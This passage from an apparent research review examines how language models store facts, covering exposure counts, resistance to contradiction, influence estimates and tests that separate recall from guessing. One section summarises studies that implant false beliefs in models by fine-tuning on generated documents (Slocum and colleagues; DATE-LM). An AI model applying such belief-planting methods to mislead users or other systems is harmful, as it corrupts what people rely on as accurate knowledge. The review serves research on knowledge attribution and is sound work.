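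Contradictions in the training data also affect closed-book confidence. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL on 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that named a different university or employer. A comparison model was trained on the same data without the second biographies. In the last layers, the entropy of the comparison model's prediction fell towards 0, while that of the model trained on contradictory biographies rose towards 1. If entropy is measured in bits, an even split between two answers gives a value of 1. Both models were trained on the original biographies, so counting only the statements that support a fact would not reveal this difference.

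### Planting a fact and then contradicting it

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, measured both closed-book recall and resistance to contradiction. They trained small models on biographies of 50,000 invented people, then asked about each person both without a passage and with one that gave a false answer. The test prompts and passages used wordings absent from each person's training text. As a control, they also checked whether the models could use a passage to answer questions about unfamiliar people.

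When each training document described a person only once, the models always kept their own answers when a passage contradicted them. The control with unfamiliar people showed that this was because the models couldn't use passages. When each document contained two paraphrased biographies of each of three people, the models learned to recall facts and to use passages. But when a passage contradicted a fact they had learned, they consistently followed the passage, even if they recalled the fact with high confidence.

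The researchers then corrupted 1% of the values in the leading paragraphs, so that copying from earlier text was occasionally wrong. As recall improved, the models switched from following passages to keeping their own answers. But they also lost much of their ability to take answers from a passage, and by the end they got only 31.5% of the answers about unfamiliar people right. This figure was 84.0% with a skewed distribution, where a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely.

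The skewed version gives the best test of frequency. The distribution's formula implies that the most frequent 5% of people received about 74% of all mentions and the least frequent 5% about 0.5%, so a person in the first group was mentioned roughly 160 times as often as a person in the second. As training continued, the models began to keep their answers about the frequent group when a passage contradicted them, but they went on following the passage for the rare group, even though they could recall some of those facts closed-book.

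Resistance also rose with closed-book probability across ten bins, but only when the training documents contained errors. With the same skewed frequencies and no errors, resistance was low in every bin. So frequency can strengthen resistance, as Jeripity Venkata's popularity results suggested, but only in a model that has learned not to rely on every passage.

Later training can also change resistance to contradiction. Kim and colleagues tested two open models before and after instruction tuning. The memorisation ratios below are calculated from the shares they report.

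| Model | Before tuning: kept / adopted | Ratio | After tuning: kept / adopted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% / 5.3% | 94% | 18.3% / 77.7% | 19% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% / 38.9% | 59% | 21.4% / 71.6% | 23% |

As with T5, fine-tuning probably changed how much the models rely on the prompt more than it changed what they store. In the artificial setting, 500 more training steps on data about 1,000 people were enough to lower or raise resistance, depending on how many errors the data contained.

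### Implanted beliefs under challenge

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a far larger model and many more documents per claim. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents included news articles and textbooks that took the claim for granted. Some claims were believable, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league in 2022, and others were absurd, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

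The researchers then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The model still affirmed most of the planted claims, sometimes citing details from the documents in support, but it rejected the more absurd ones more readily. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

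Every claim had the same number of documents, so exposure can't explain these differences. The most likely explanation is that the absurd claims conflicted with much more of the knowledge in the weights. The main experiments test only one level of exposure, so they show that heavy training can produce resistance but not how resistance grows with exposure. The scoring also leaves out ambiguous replies, so a model that shifted from affirming a claim to answering ambiguously could look more resistant than it was.

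Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the claims in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompted model used the claims in practical tasks but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even a model specially trained to believe facts in its prompt resisted push-back less than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Resistance to challenge can therefore help distinguish a claim held in the weights from one supplied in the prompt when both lead to the same answer to a neutral question.

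### Models trained without names

The opposite approach is to remove facts from the training data. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they automatically replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. On LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model had a closed-book accuracy of 34.7%, and its counterpart trained on the anonymised text had 3.9%.

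The 3.9% is about a ninth of the standard model's accuracy, but guessing probably accounts for more than that. A standard model has learned that London is a common birthplace and can guess it for someone it has stored nothing about, but an anonymised model has seen few place names to guess from. The procedure also masks names in the questions, so the model couldn't have connected a question with a particular person even if it had stored something about them. Zucchet and colleagues' baseline is a better correction for guessing, because it keeps the information about which answers are common and removes only the link to the individual.

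The 3.9% may not all be guesswork either, because the program missed 10–13% of the names, left dates and numbers in place, and couldn't hide people whom a text identifies by description. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on each benchmark's training questions, which could have taught the models some common answers. They didn't test consistency across rewordings. The anonymised models made better use of supplied evidence, but that isn't the same as following a passage that contradicts a stored fact.

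### How each measure responds to dose

The table shows what each of the main experiments varied and which measures it recorded.

| Study | What varied | Closed-book measure | Test in new wording | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One or ten exposures; identical or paraphrased text | Log-probability | Yes | No |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Number of people and their frequency | Loss and accuracy | Yes | No |
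| Allen-Zhu and Li | Number of wordings and order of sentences | Accuracy | Yes, as questions | No |
| Behnia and colleagues | Templates per fact and length of training | Accuracy | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Frequency, repetition and errors | Accuracy and probability | Yes | Yes |
| Slocum and colleagues | Plausibility, at one dose | Share of replies that fit the claim | Yes, in varied tasks | Yes, by argument |
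| Cohen and colleagues | Names present or masked | Accuracy | No | No |

Closed-book probability has the clearest dose–response curve. Chang and colleagues saw it rise after single exposures and fall between them, and no study has shown this pattern for either of the other measures. The evidence for resistance to contradiction comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' small models, where the effect of frequency disappears when the training documents contain no errors. None of these studies measured paraphrase consistency.

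The missing experiment would train one model on invented facts, with each fact appearing, say, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. It would vary the number of wordings separately and record all three measures for every fact. It would also repeat the conflict test after instruction tuning, which changed resistance substantially in Pythia and OLMo. OLMo's public checkpoints and training data make such a study possible, although 1,000 exposures at Chang and colleagues' interval of 100 steps would take 100,000 training steps.

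## Agreement with influence estimates

An exposure count gives the same weight to every training document that mentions a fact. An influence estimate puts a number on what one particular document contributed. The influence of a document on an answer is the change in the answer's log-probability if the document had been missing from training:

influence = log P(answer | trained on everything) − log P(answer | trained without the document)

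If a model gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.89 and would have given it 0.88 without one encyclopaedia article (invented figures), the article's influence is ln(0.89/0.88), or about 0.011. A negative value would mean that the article lowered the answer's probability.

One might expect strongly stored facts to have highly influential documents behind them. For single documents, the opposite is more likely.

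### Three ways to calculate influence

Leave-one-out retraining applies the definition literally by removing the document, retraining the model from scratch and comparing the two probabilities. C4, a widely used collection of web text, has 365 million passages, so covering all of them would take 365 million training runs. Even then, the estimates might be unreliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the result is very sensitive to random differences between runs. Two models trained on the same data in different orders give slightly different probabilities, and one document's effect can easily be smaller than that difference.

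Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers, one per weight, that record how quickly the model's loss changes as each weight changes. (For an answer, the loss is −log P(answer).) With N training documents, the estimate is:

influence ≈ (1/N) × gradient(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient(document)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying its inverse by the document's gradient estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly less in training. Multiplying that shift by the answer's gradient converts it into a change in the answer's log-probability. Most implementations drop the 1/N, which doesn't affect the ranking of documents.

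The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC does this with smaller matrices for each layer. *TRAK* (2023) first compresses the gradients by random projection. Storage is still a burden, and *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method spent 96% of its query time loading stored gradients. LoRIF's compression made reusable estimates feasible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, not a whole pretraining corpus.

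The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a large language model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

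Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. The result is positive if a small training step on the document would make the answer more probable. A variant called TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints of the model, so it needs only one gradient per document at each checkpoint. TracIn estimates how much training on a document improved the answer. This differs from leave-one-out influence, because without that document the model might have learned the same fact from another one.

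### Why strong facts can have weak influences

The network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the answer is one token with logit s, then

p = eˢ / (sum of e^logit over all tokens)

log p = s − log(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

The derivative of log p with respect to s is therefore 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lowering the logit by 0.1 reduces the log-probability by about 0.05 in the uncertain case and 0.001 in the confident one, so the same change has about one-fiftieth of the effect on the confident answer.

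Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the factor 1 − p applies to the entire gradient. For every weight, the gradient of the usual loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradient of the negative log-odds does not vanish as the model becomes confident. The factor can also enter the calculation twice, once for the answer and once for the same token in the training document. If both probabilities are 0.5, the two factors multiply to 0.25, and if both are 0.99, to 0.0001. The inverse Hessian can offset some of this shrinkage, since the loss is also flatter where the model is confident.

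To illustrate this with a toy model of a fact with many sources, suppose that n passages state the fact and that the probability of the answer is p = n/(n + 10). This is an invented formula, chosen only because it rises quickly at first and then levels off.

| Supporting passages | p | Fall in p if one is removed | Sum of the single falls | Fall in p if all are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
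| 10 | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.0008 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

As the fact gets stronger, the effect of removing one passage shrinks almost to nothing, while the effect of removing all of them grows. Ranking these four facts by single-document influence would exactly reverse their order by probability. Adding up the single influences doesn't solve the problem, because the sum rises and then falls. With 1,000 passages, the sum is only about 1% of their combined effect.

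Influence functions have the same weakness with groups, since the usual estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Suppose that removing every passage about a fact lowers the answer's logit by 5, starting from p = 0.99. The probability falls to about 0.40 and the log-probability falls by 0.91. The linear estimate of the fall in log-probability is only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, where 0.01 is the slope at the starting point, 1 − p.

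The standard test of influence estimates is unlikely to reveal this error. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines this test, the linear datamodeling score, as a comparison of predicted and actual outputs for models retrained on random subsets of the data. If each subset contains half the documents, it keeps about 500 of the sources for a fact that has 1,000. In the toy model, the fact's probability then stays within about 0.001 of 0.98 in most subsets, and noise between training runs would hide such small differences. The test is more informative for facts with only a few sources.

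### What normalising the gradients changes

Some training passages have very large gradients, often because the passages are long, and these can appear influential for almost any question. Researchers therefore often divide each gradient by its norm, so that the score depends only on the gradient's direction.

Normalising the gradient also changes what the scores mean. For a one-token answer, the factor 1 − p affects only the gradient's length, so normalising removes it completely. Documents can then score as high for an answer with a probability of 0.99 as for one with a probability of 0.5. The scores can still rank documents for one question, but they no longer estimate how much the answer's probability would change. A correlation between strength and unnormalised influence may mostly reflect the factor 1 − p, while a correlation that uses normalised scores no longer concerns influence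 as defined above.

Normalising doesn't correct the imbalance between tokens within a document. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and tokens that the model predicts confidently still contribute little to that sum. If the model predicts the name Ljubljana with near certainty, the name may contribute less than an adjective elsewhere in the passage to which the model gave a low probability.

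### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect the answer

Fact tracing is the attempt to find the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a now outdated model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts whose facts were already labelled. To test the tracing methods, they chose facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, every method ranked a few hundred candidate sentences, including all the ones that stated the fact.

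TracIn was compared with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, without using the model. On a scale where 100 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranked first, BM25 scored 77.6. TracIn scored 48.6 with gradients from fine-tuning and 62.4 with gradients from the earlier pretraining, before the model had learned these facts.

The researchers suspect saturation, meaning that once a model knows a fact, there is little gradient left to trace. A second test supports this. It used invented facts that the model couldn't have known beforehand, with varied names and wordings, and TracIn scored 100 while BM25 scored 87.7. But the test also reduced the number of shared words, which BM25 depends on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saturation.

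A method that scores low on this benchmark may still measure influence well, because the benchmark rewards finding sentences that state the fact, and other sentences may have done more to produce the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested separately how well methods find sentences that state a fact and how well they measure influence. (This is not the team led by Chang and Park that planted facts during pretraining.) They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, uses normalised gradients and an approximate Hessian.

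A passage's tail-patch score is the change in the answer's probability after training the finished model for one more step on that passage. The table shows the average score over the ten passages that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 82.6% | +0.54 |
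| Gradient similarity, not normalised | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient similarity, normalised | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as BM25's did. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

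Many of the influential passages seem to make the answer a more likely guess. When the question was which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it was the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. About 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

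The tail-patch score, however, measures how much one more training step on a passage raises the answer's probability in a fully trained model, not the effect of removing the passage from the training data. An answer that already has a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, so a passage may score low because the model has already learned the fact from it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares tail-patch scores with full retraining, but only for four samples of generated text, none chosen to test a fact.

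Saturation may also appear in TrackStar's results by frequency. Nearly 40% of the passages it ranked highest stated the fact when the subject and answer occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages, but the share was lower when they did so in 10,000 or more. Part of that drop comes from faulty questions, such as one that asks which country "City" is in. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learns very common facts early, which leaves small gradients at the end of training. If so, influence estimates are least informative about the facts that the model probably stores best.

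Influence also depends on word order. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that it fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a text came in the opposite order. A sentence that mentions Ljubljana before Slovenia may therefore have little influence on the answer to a question that gives the country and asks for the capital, although a co-occurrence count treats both orders the same. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reversing a question lowers recall more than rewording it does.

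### Removing documents and training again

Counterfactual memorisation makes retraining more affordable by letting every run provide evidence about every document. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained many models on different random subsets of the data, so that each text x was present for some models and absent for others:

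mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Zhang and colleagues compare the accuracy on a text of models trained with and without it. According to a survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), they used 400 models, and the texts with high scores were mostly unusual ones, such as tables, bullet lists and text in capitals. The measure is designed to discount general knowledge. A page that gives Slovenia's capital should score close to zero for that fact, because the models trained without the page have read the fact elsewhere. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model stores a fact very securely or never learned it. Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which measures how training on one text changes accuracy on another. Applied to a question and its answer, it would come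 close to leave-one-out influence with the noise averaged out.

More recent studies remove all the documents about a fact at once. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and tested 3,221 facts whose subject and answer occur together at least ten times. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of a statement. For each learned fact, they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the answer, as well as sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

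Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%, but many more facts were lost and gained than this suggests. The first model had learned about 660 facts, and the second lacked 261 of them, roughly 40%. The second must therefore have gained about 160 facts that the first lacked. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. Without the Warsaw sentences, for example, the model could name Prague rather than Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Each model was trained only once, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance.

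About 60% of the learned facts survived the removal of relevant sentences. The same procedure had a much larger effect on one point of grammar, the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. Accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing, in a model of similar scale. Facts seem to have more indirect support, or the filter missed more of their sources.

Other work suggests that missed sources are part of the reason. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed facts from Persian training text and found that deleting sentences with both names was not enough to make a fact unseen. The model may have connected names in neighbouring sentences, or it may have carried the fact over from English. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding relevant documents promotes learning and removing them suppresses it, but that neither works every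 time. Removing a group of documents tests storage more directly than any single-document score does, but the result depends on how well the search identifies the group.

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence estimates on the facts that disappeared, for which the deleted sentences probably did matter. They scored the deleted sentences together with five million randomly chosen ones. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for each fact, on average only 19% named both subject and answer, while 66% named just one. The 19% is still far above chance, because sentences with both names are rare in such a pool. The 66% aren't all mistakes, because the deletion also removed many sentences with only one name. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. The researchers attribute their high ranking to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight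 in a very short text.

Yu and colleagues tested how the number of source documents affects how well influence methods trace an answer to them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that always return the same value, so only the planted documents could have taught the model the answers. When each function had one document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each had 50, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among the top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%.

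This seems to match the toy model, but the explanation must be partly different, because the ranking would not change if every relevant document's influence shrank equally while the irrelevant ones stayed at zero. The ranking suffers because the few tokens in each document that state the fact count for little and the rest add noise. Switching to log-odds gradients and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document brought gradient similarity and EK-FAC to nearly perfect recall on this task. The gains were smaller on a task with more complicated rules.

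Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark and retrained a small mT5 model, averaging over eight runs. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% when they removed the documents TRAK originally chose and by 40% when they removed those chosen using log-odds. With EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they made both changes. The factor 1 − p had pushed many influential documents down the ranking. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives further evidence that the rankings partly reflect causal effects. It planted false facts, such as replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained. Removing examples chosen by influence made the false answers rarer than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

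### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies correlates closed-book probability, paraphrase consistency or resistance to contradiction with influence fact by fact, and possibly no published study does. The closest is perhaps *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which traces the confidence that OLMo models state in words to training examples. For two of three models, more than half of the most influential examples were about confidence rather than the subject of the question. This helps explain where stated confidence comes from, but doesn't show whether confident answers have more or less influential sources.

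The missing study could extend the experiment on invented facts that the previous section proposed. Researchers would train, for example, 40 more models, each on data that omits all passages about a random half of the facts. Each fact would then be present in the training data of about 20 models and absent from that of about 20. If, for illustration, the probability of an answer typically varied by 0.1 between runs, comparing the two groups would estimate the effect of removing a fact's passages with a standard error of about 0.03.

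Retraining couldn't verify the influence of a single document on the most frequent facts. With the same noise, just bringing the standard error down to the size of a 0.00001 effect would take about 200 million runs with the document and as many without it. The study would have to use influence functions for these facts, and check influence functions against retraining only for facts with few passages.

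If the toy model is roughly right, closed-book probability should correlate negatively with the influence of a typical single passage about the fact and positively with the effect of removing all such passages. The positive correlation would arise partly because an answer can't lose more probability than it had. Resistance to contradiction and paraphrase consistency would give a fairer test, especially among facts with the same number of passages.

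A better measure might be the number of passages researchers can remove before the model changes its answer. In the toy model, a fact with 100 passages can lose 90 before its probability drops below 0.5, and a fact with 1,000 can lose 990. Measuring this would require training models on different fractions of each fact's passages. Unlike single-document influence, this number rises with the strength of the fact, and keeps rising after the closed-book probability has levelled off near 1.

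## High scores without a stored fact, and stored facts with low scores

Retraining a model without certain passages shows whether an answer depended on them, but most researchers can only question a finished model. They can then mistake a good guess for a stored fact, or conclude that the model lacks a fact when their prompt simply failed to bring it out.

### Answers that come from a name

BERT's scores on LAMA led researchers to suggest that such models might replace databases of facts. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that part of BERT's score came from clues in the names in the questions. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

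Two filters removed questions that a name could give away. The first deleted any question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which a person's first name or surname is common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages. The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both.

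The difficulty of the remaining questions can't explain much of the drop in accuracy. When BERT received a vector that stands for the person or thing, in place of its name, accuracy was 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% afterwards. The filters do discard some facts that BERT may have stored, because a model can know that Marais spoke French and also be able to guess it.

### Telling recall from guesswork

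Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, turned this idea into a procedure for sorting a model's answers. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all now dated, using ParaRel's sentence patterns and three criteria:

- The answer must be of the right type, such as a place when the sentence is about a birthplace.
- The model must be confident, which means that the same answer is among its top three for at least five wordings.
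- No shortcut should explain the answer. The researchers checked whether it overlaps with the subject's name, whether the name alone suggests it and whether the rest of the sentence suggests it.

An answer that the model gives for only one wording of the prompt counts as guesswork. To count as exact recall, an answer must be confident, correct and free of detected shortcuts, and its subject must have at least 1,000 Wikipedia page views. The researchers collected examples of confident answers that come from shortcuts by using a name generator to create subjects that can't have appeared in the models' training data.

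Paraphrase consistency barely distinguishes the invented subjects from the real ones. GPT-2 XL had Ukraine among its top three answers for the citizenship of the invented "Serok Nuvrome" in six wordings of the prompt, and Singapore among its top three for the real Thomas Ong in seven. The researchers collected 8,352 such prompts about invented subjects for GPT-2 XL and 1,322 prompts that met the standard for exact recall. These totals don't show how often the model guesses, because the researchers decided how many names to generate.

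The confidence rule is also easier to pass for some relations than others. Birthplace has five sentence patterns, so the answer has to be in the top three for all five, while country of origin has 16 patterns.

An answer can pass all the filters and still be a guess. GPT-2 XL gave another 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects, and the filters detected no shortcut in any of them. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, for example, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Asking about invented subjects is therefore a more reliable check than listing every shortcut in advance.

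Correct answers about real subjects have the same problem. CounterFact is a question set that researchers have often used to study where models store facts. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL could have used a shortcut for 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact facts it gets right. About 365 had subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views.

The model's internal workings distinguished exact recall from guesses and shortcuts more clearly than consistency did. The researchers disrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. For exact recall, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single location was decisive for answers from shortcuts. A small classifier used these results to sort examples into these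 three types and a fourth, ordinary text with no fact to complete. Its accuracy was 72–78%, compared with 25% by chance.

That is promising, but the examples of exact recall all involved fairly popular subjects and the examples of shortcuts all involved invented ones, so the classifier may partly detect whether a name is familiar. A harder test would use only well-known people and compare facts that can be guessed from their names with facts that can't.

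### Changing the subject of the question

These studies suggest three controls that a researcher can run on any model:

- Replace the subject with an invented one that has a similar name. If the answer stays equally probable, the model doesn't need to have stored anything about the real subject.
- Remove the subject by writing "he", "she" or "it". This shows how far the rest of the sentence suggests the answer. KaRR makes a similar correction when it leaves the subject open.
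- Choose real subjects with misleading names, such as Ceccaldi. A right answer is then strong evidence of storage, because a guess based on the name would be wrong.

This example, with invented people and figures, shows why the choice of control matters. Marcello Bertolini is an obscure Italian violinist who appears nowhere in a model's training data. Henrik Solberg is a Chilean chemist whose nationality the model learned from 40 documents. A researcher asks the model for each man's nationality, rewords the question seven times and then shows the model ten passages that each name a different country.

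| | Bertolini, Italy (guessed) | Solberg, Chile (stored) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer probability | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Wordings with this answer | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Answer kept against a passage | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Probability with "this person" instead of the name | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Probability for an invented person with a similar name | 0.90 | 0.004 |

The guess about Marcello Bertolini scores higher than the stored fact about Solberg on all three measures. The guess resists contradiction better because a passage that describes Bertolini as Mongolian conflicts with what the model has stored about Italian names, whereas Solberg's Norwegian-sounding name counts against the stored answer.

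Comparing Bertolini's name with a similar invented one shows that the model is guessing. It gives "Italy" a probability of 0.90 for the invented "Sandro Vitelli", and Bertolini's own name raises that by a factor of only 1.02. For Solberg, the factor is about 138. Removing the name doesn't reveal the guess, because "Italy" is 15 times as probable with Bertolini's name as without it, which looks like knowledge about him. If the model also answers "Italy" for Vitelli in all seven wordings and keeps that answer against nine passages, none of Bertolini's high scores is evidence of a stored fact.

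However, the control can't show that the fact is missing, because the scores might look the same if the model had read about Bertolini. To find out, the researcher would have to ask something the model can't guess from his name, such as who taught him the violin.

### Facts that a model learned in one direction

A model can also score low on a fact it has stored. The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their main experiment, as summarised in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

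A reversal test is fair only if the reverse question is valid, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid question. A model that has stored someone's birthplace as London can't be expected to name that person when asked who was born in London.

Several teams have since reduced the problem through training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data. Their 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, up from almost none.

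It is less clear whether a model that fails the reverse question has stored the fact. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options instead of asking an open question, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but struggle to produce the answer to the reverse question.

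Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reach a different view after examining models trained with methods meant to fix reversal failures. The models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the first name from the second, and their internal representations looked like separate entries for the two directions. If the entries are separate, a low score on the reverse question can accurately reflect a weakly stored reverse entry.

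Both findings may be true. Calderon and colleagues used real facts from Wikipedia, which other pages probably state in both orders, whereas an experimenter can restrict an invented fact to one order. Multiple choice also lets a model rule out wrong options without recalling the right one. A researcher should score each direction separately rather than average them into one measure of strength.

### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

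A model may also assign a very low probability to an answer that its internal states rank first. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. For each question, they scored a set of right and wrong answers and calculated

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A K of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. The researchers compared scores from the model's output probabilities with those from a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer.

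They tested three open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters each (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as the name of a person's spouse or a book's author. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. P(True) was the best output-based score throughout. The probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

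For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

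That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had produced only four different wrong answers. A random scorer would rank both correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") above the wrong ones once in 15 tries. The questions about spouses appear to have averaged 100 or more different answers each, so a random scorer would almost never succeed.

### Whether the probe adds the knowledge

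A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could contribute information that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this most directly by keeping test questions out of the training data and filtering out people who appeared in both sets. With 500 training questions per relation, a linear probe can't have learned who married whom in the test set, but it could have learned what a plausible answer looks like. Its correct training examples matched the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces odd answers. A complete, official name such as "Volvo Buses" might therefore score well because of its form.

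Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the objection more precise in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 without a probe. The cut-off between the two answers was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was only about 0.01.

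They also found that a probe still scored 0.82 after they removed the premises, apparently based on how plausible each conclusion sounded. When models wrote their own conclusions, a baseline that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length, matched or beat the probes.

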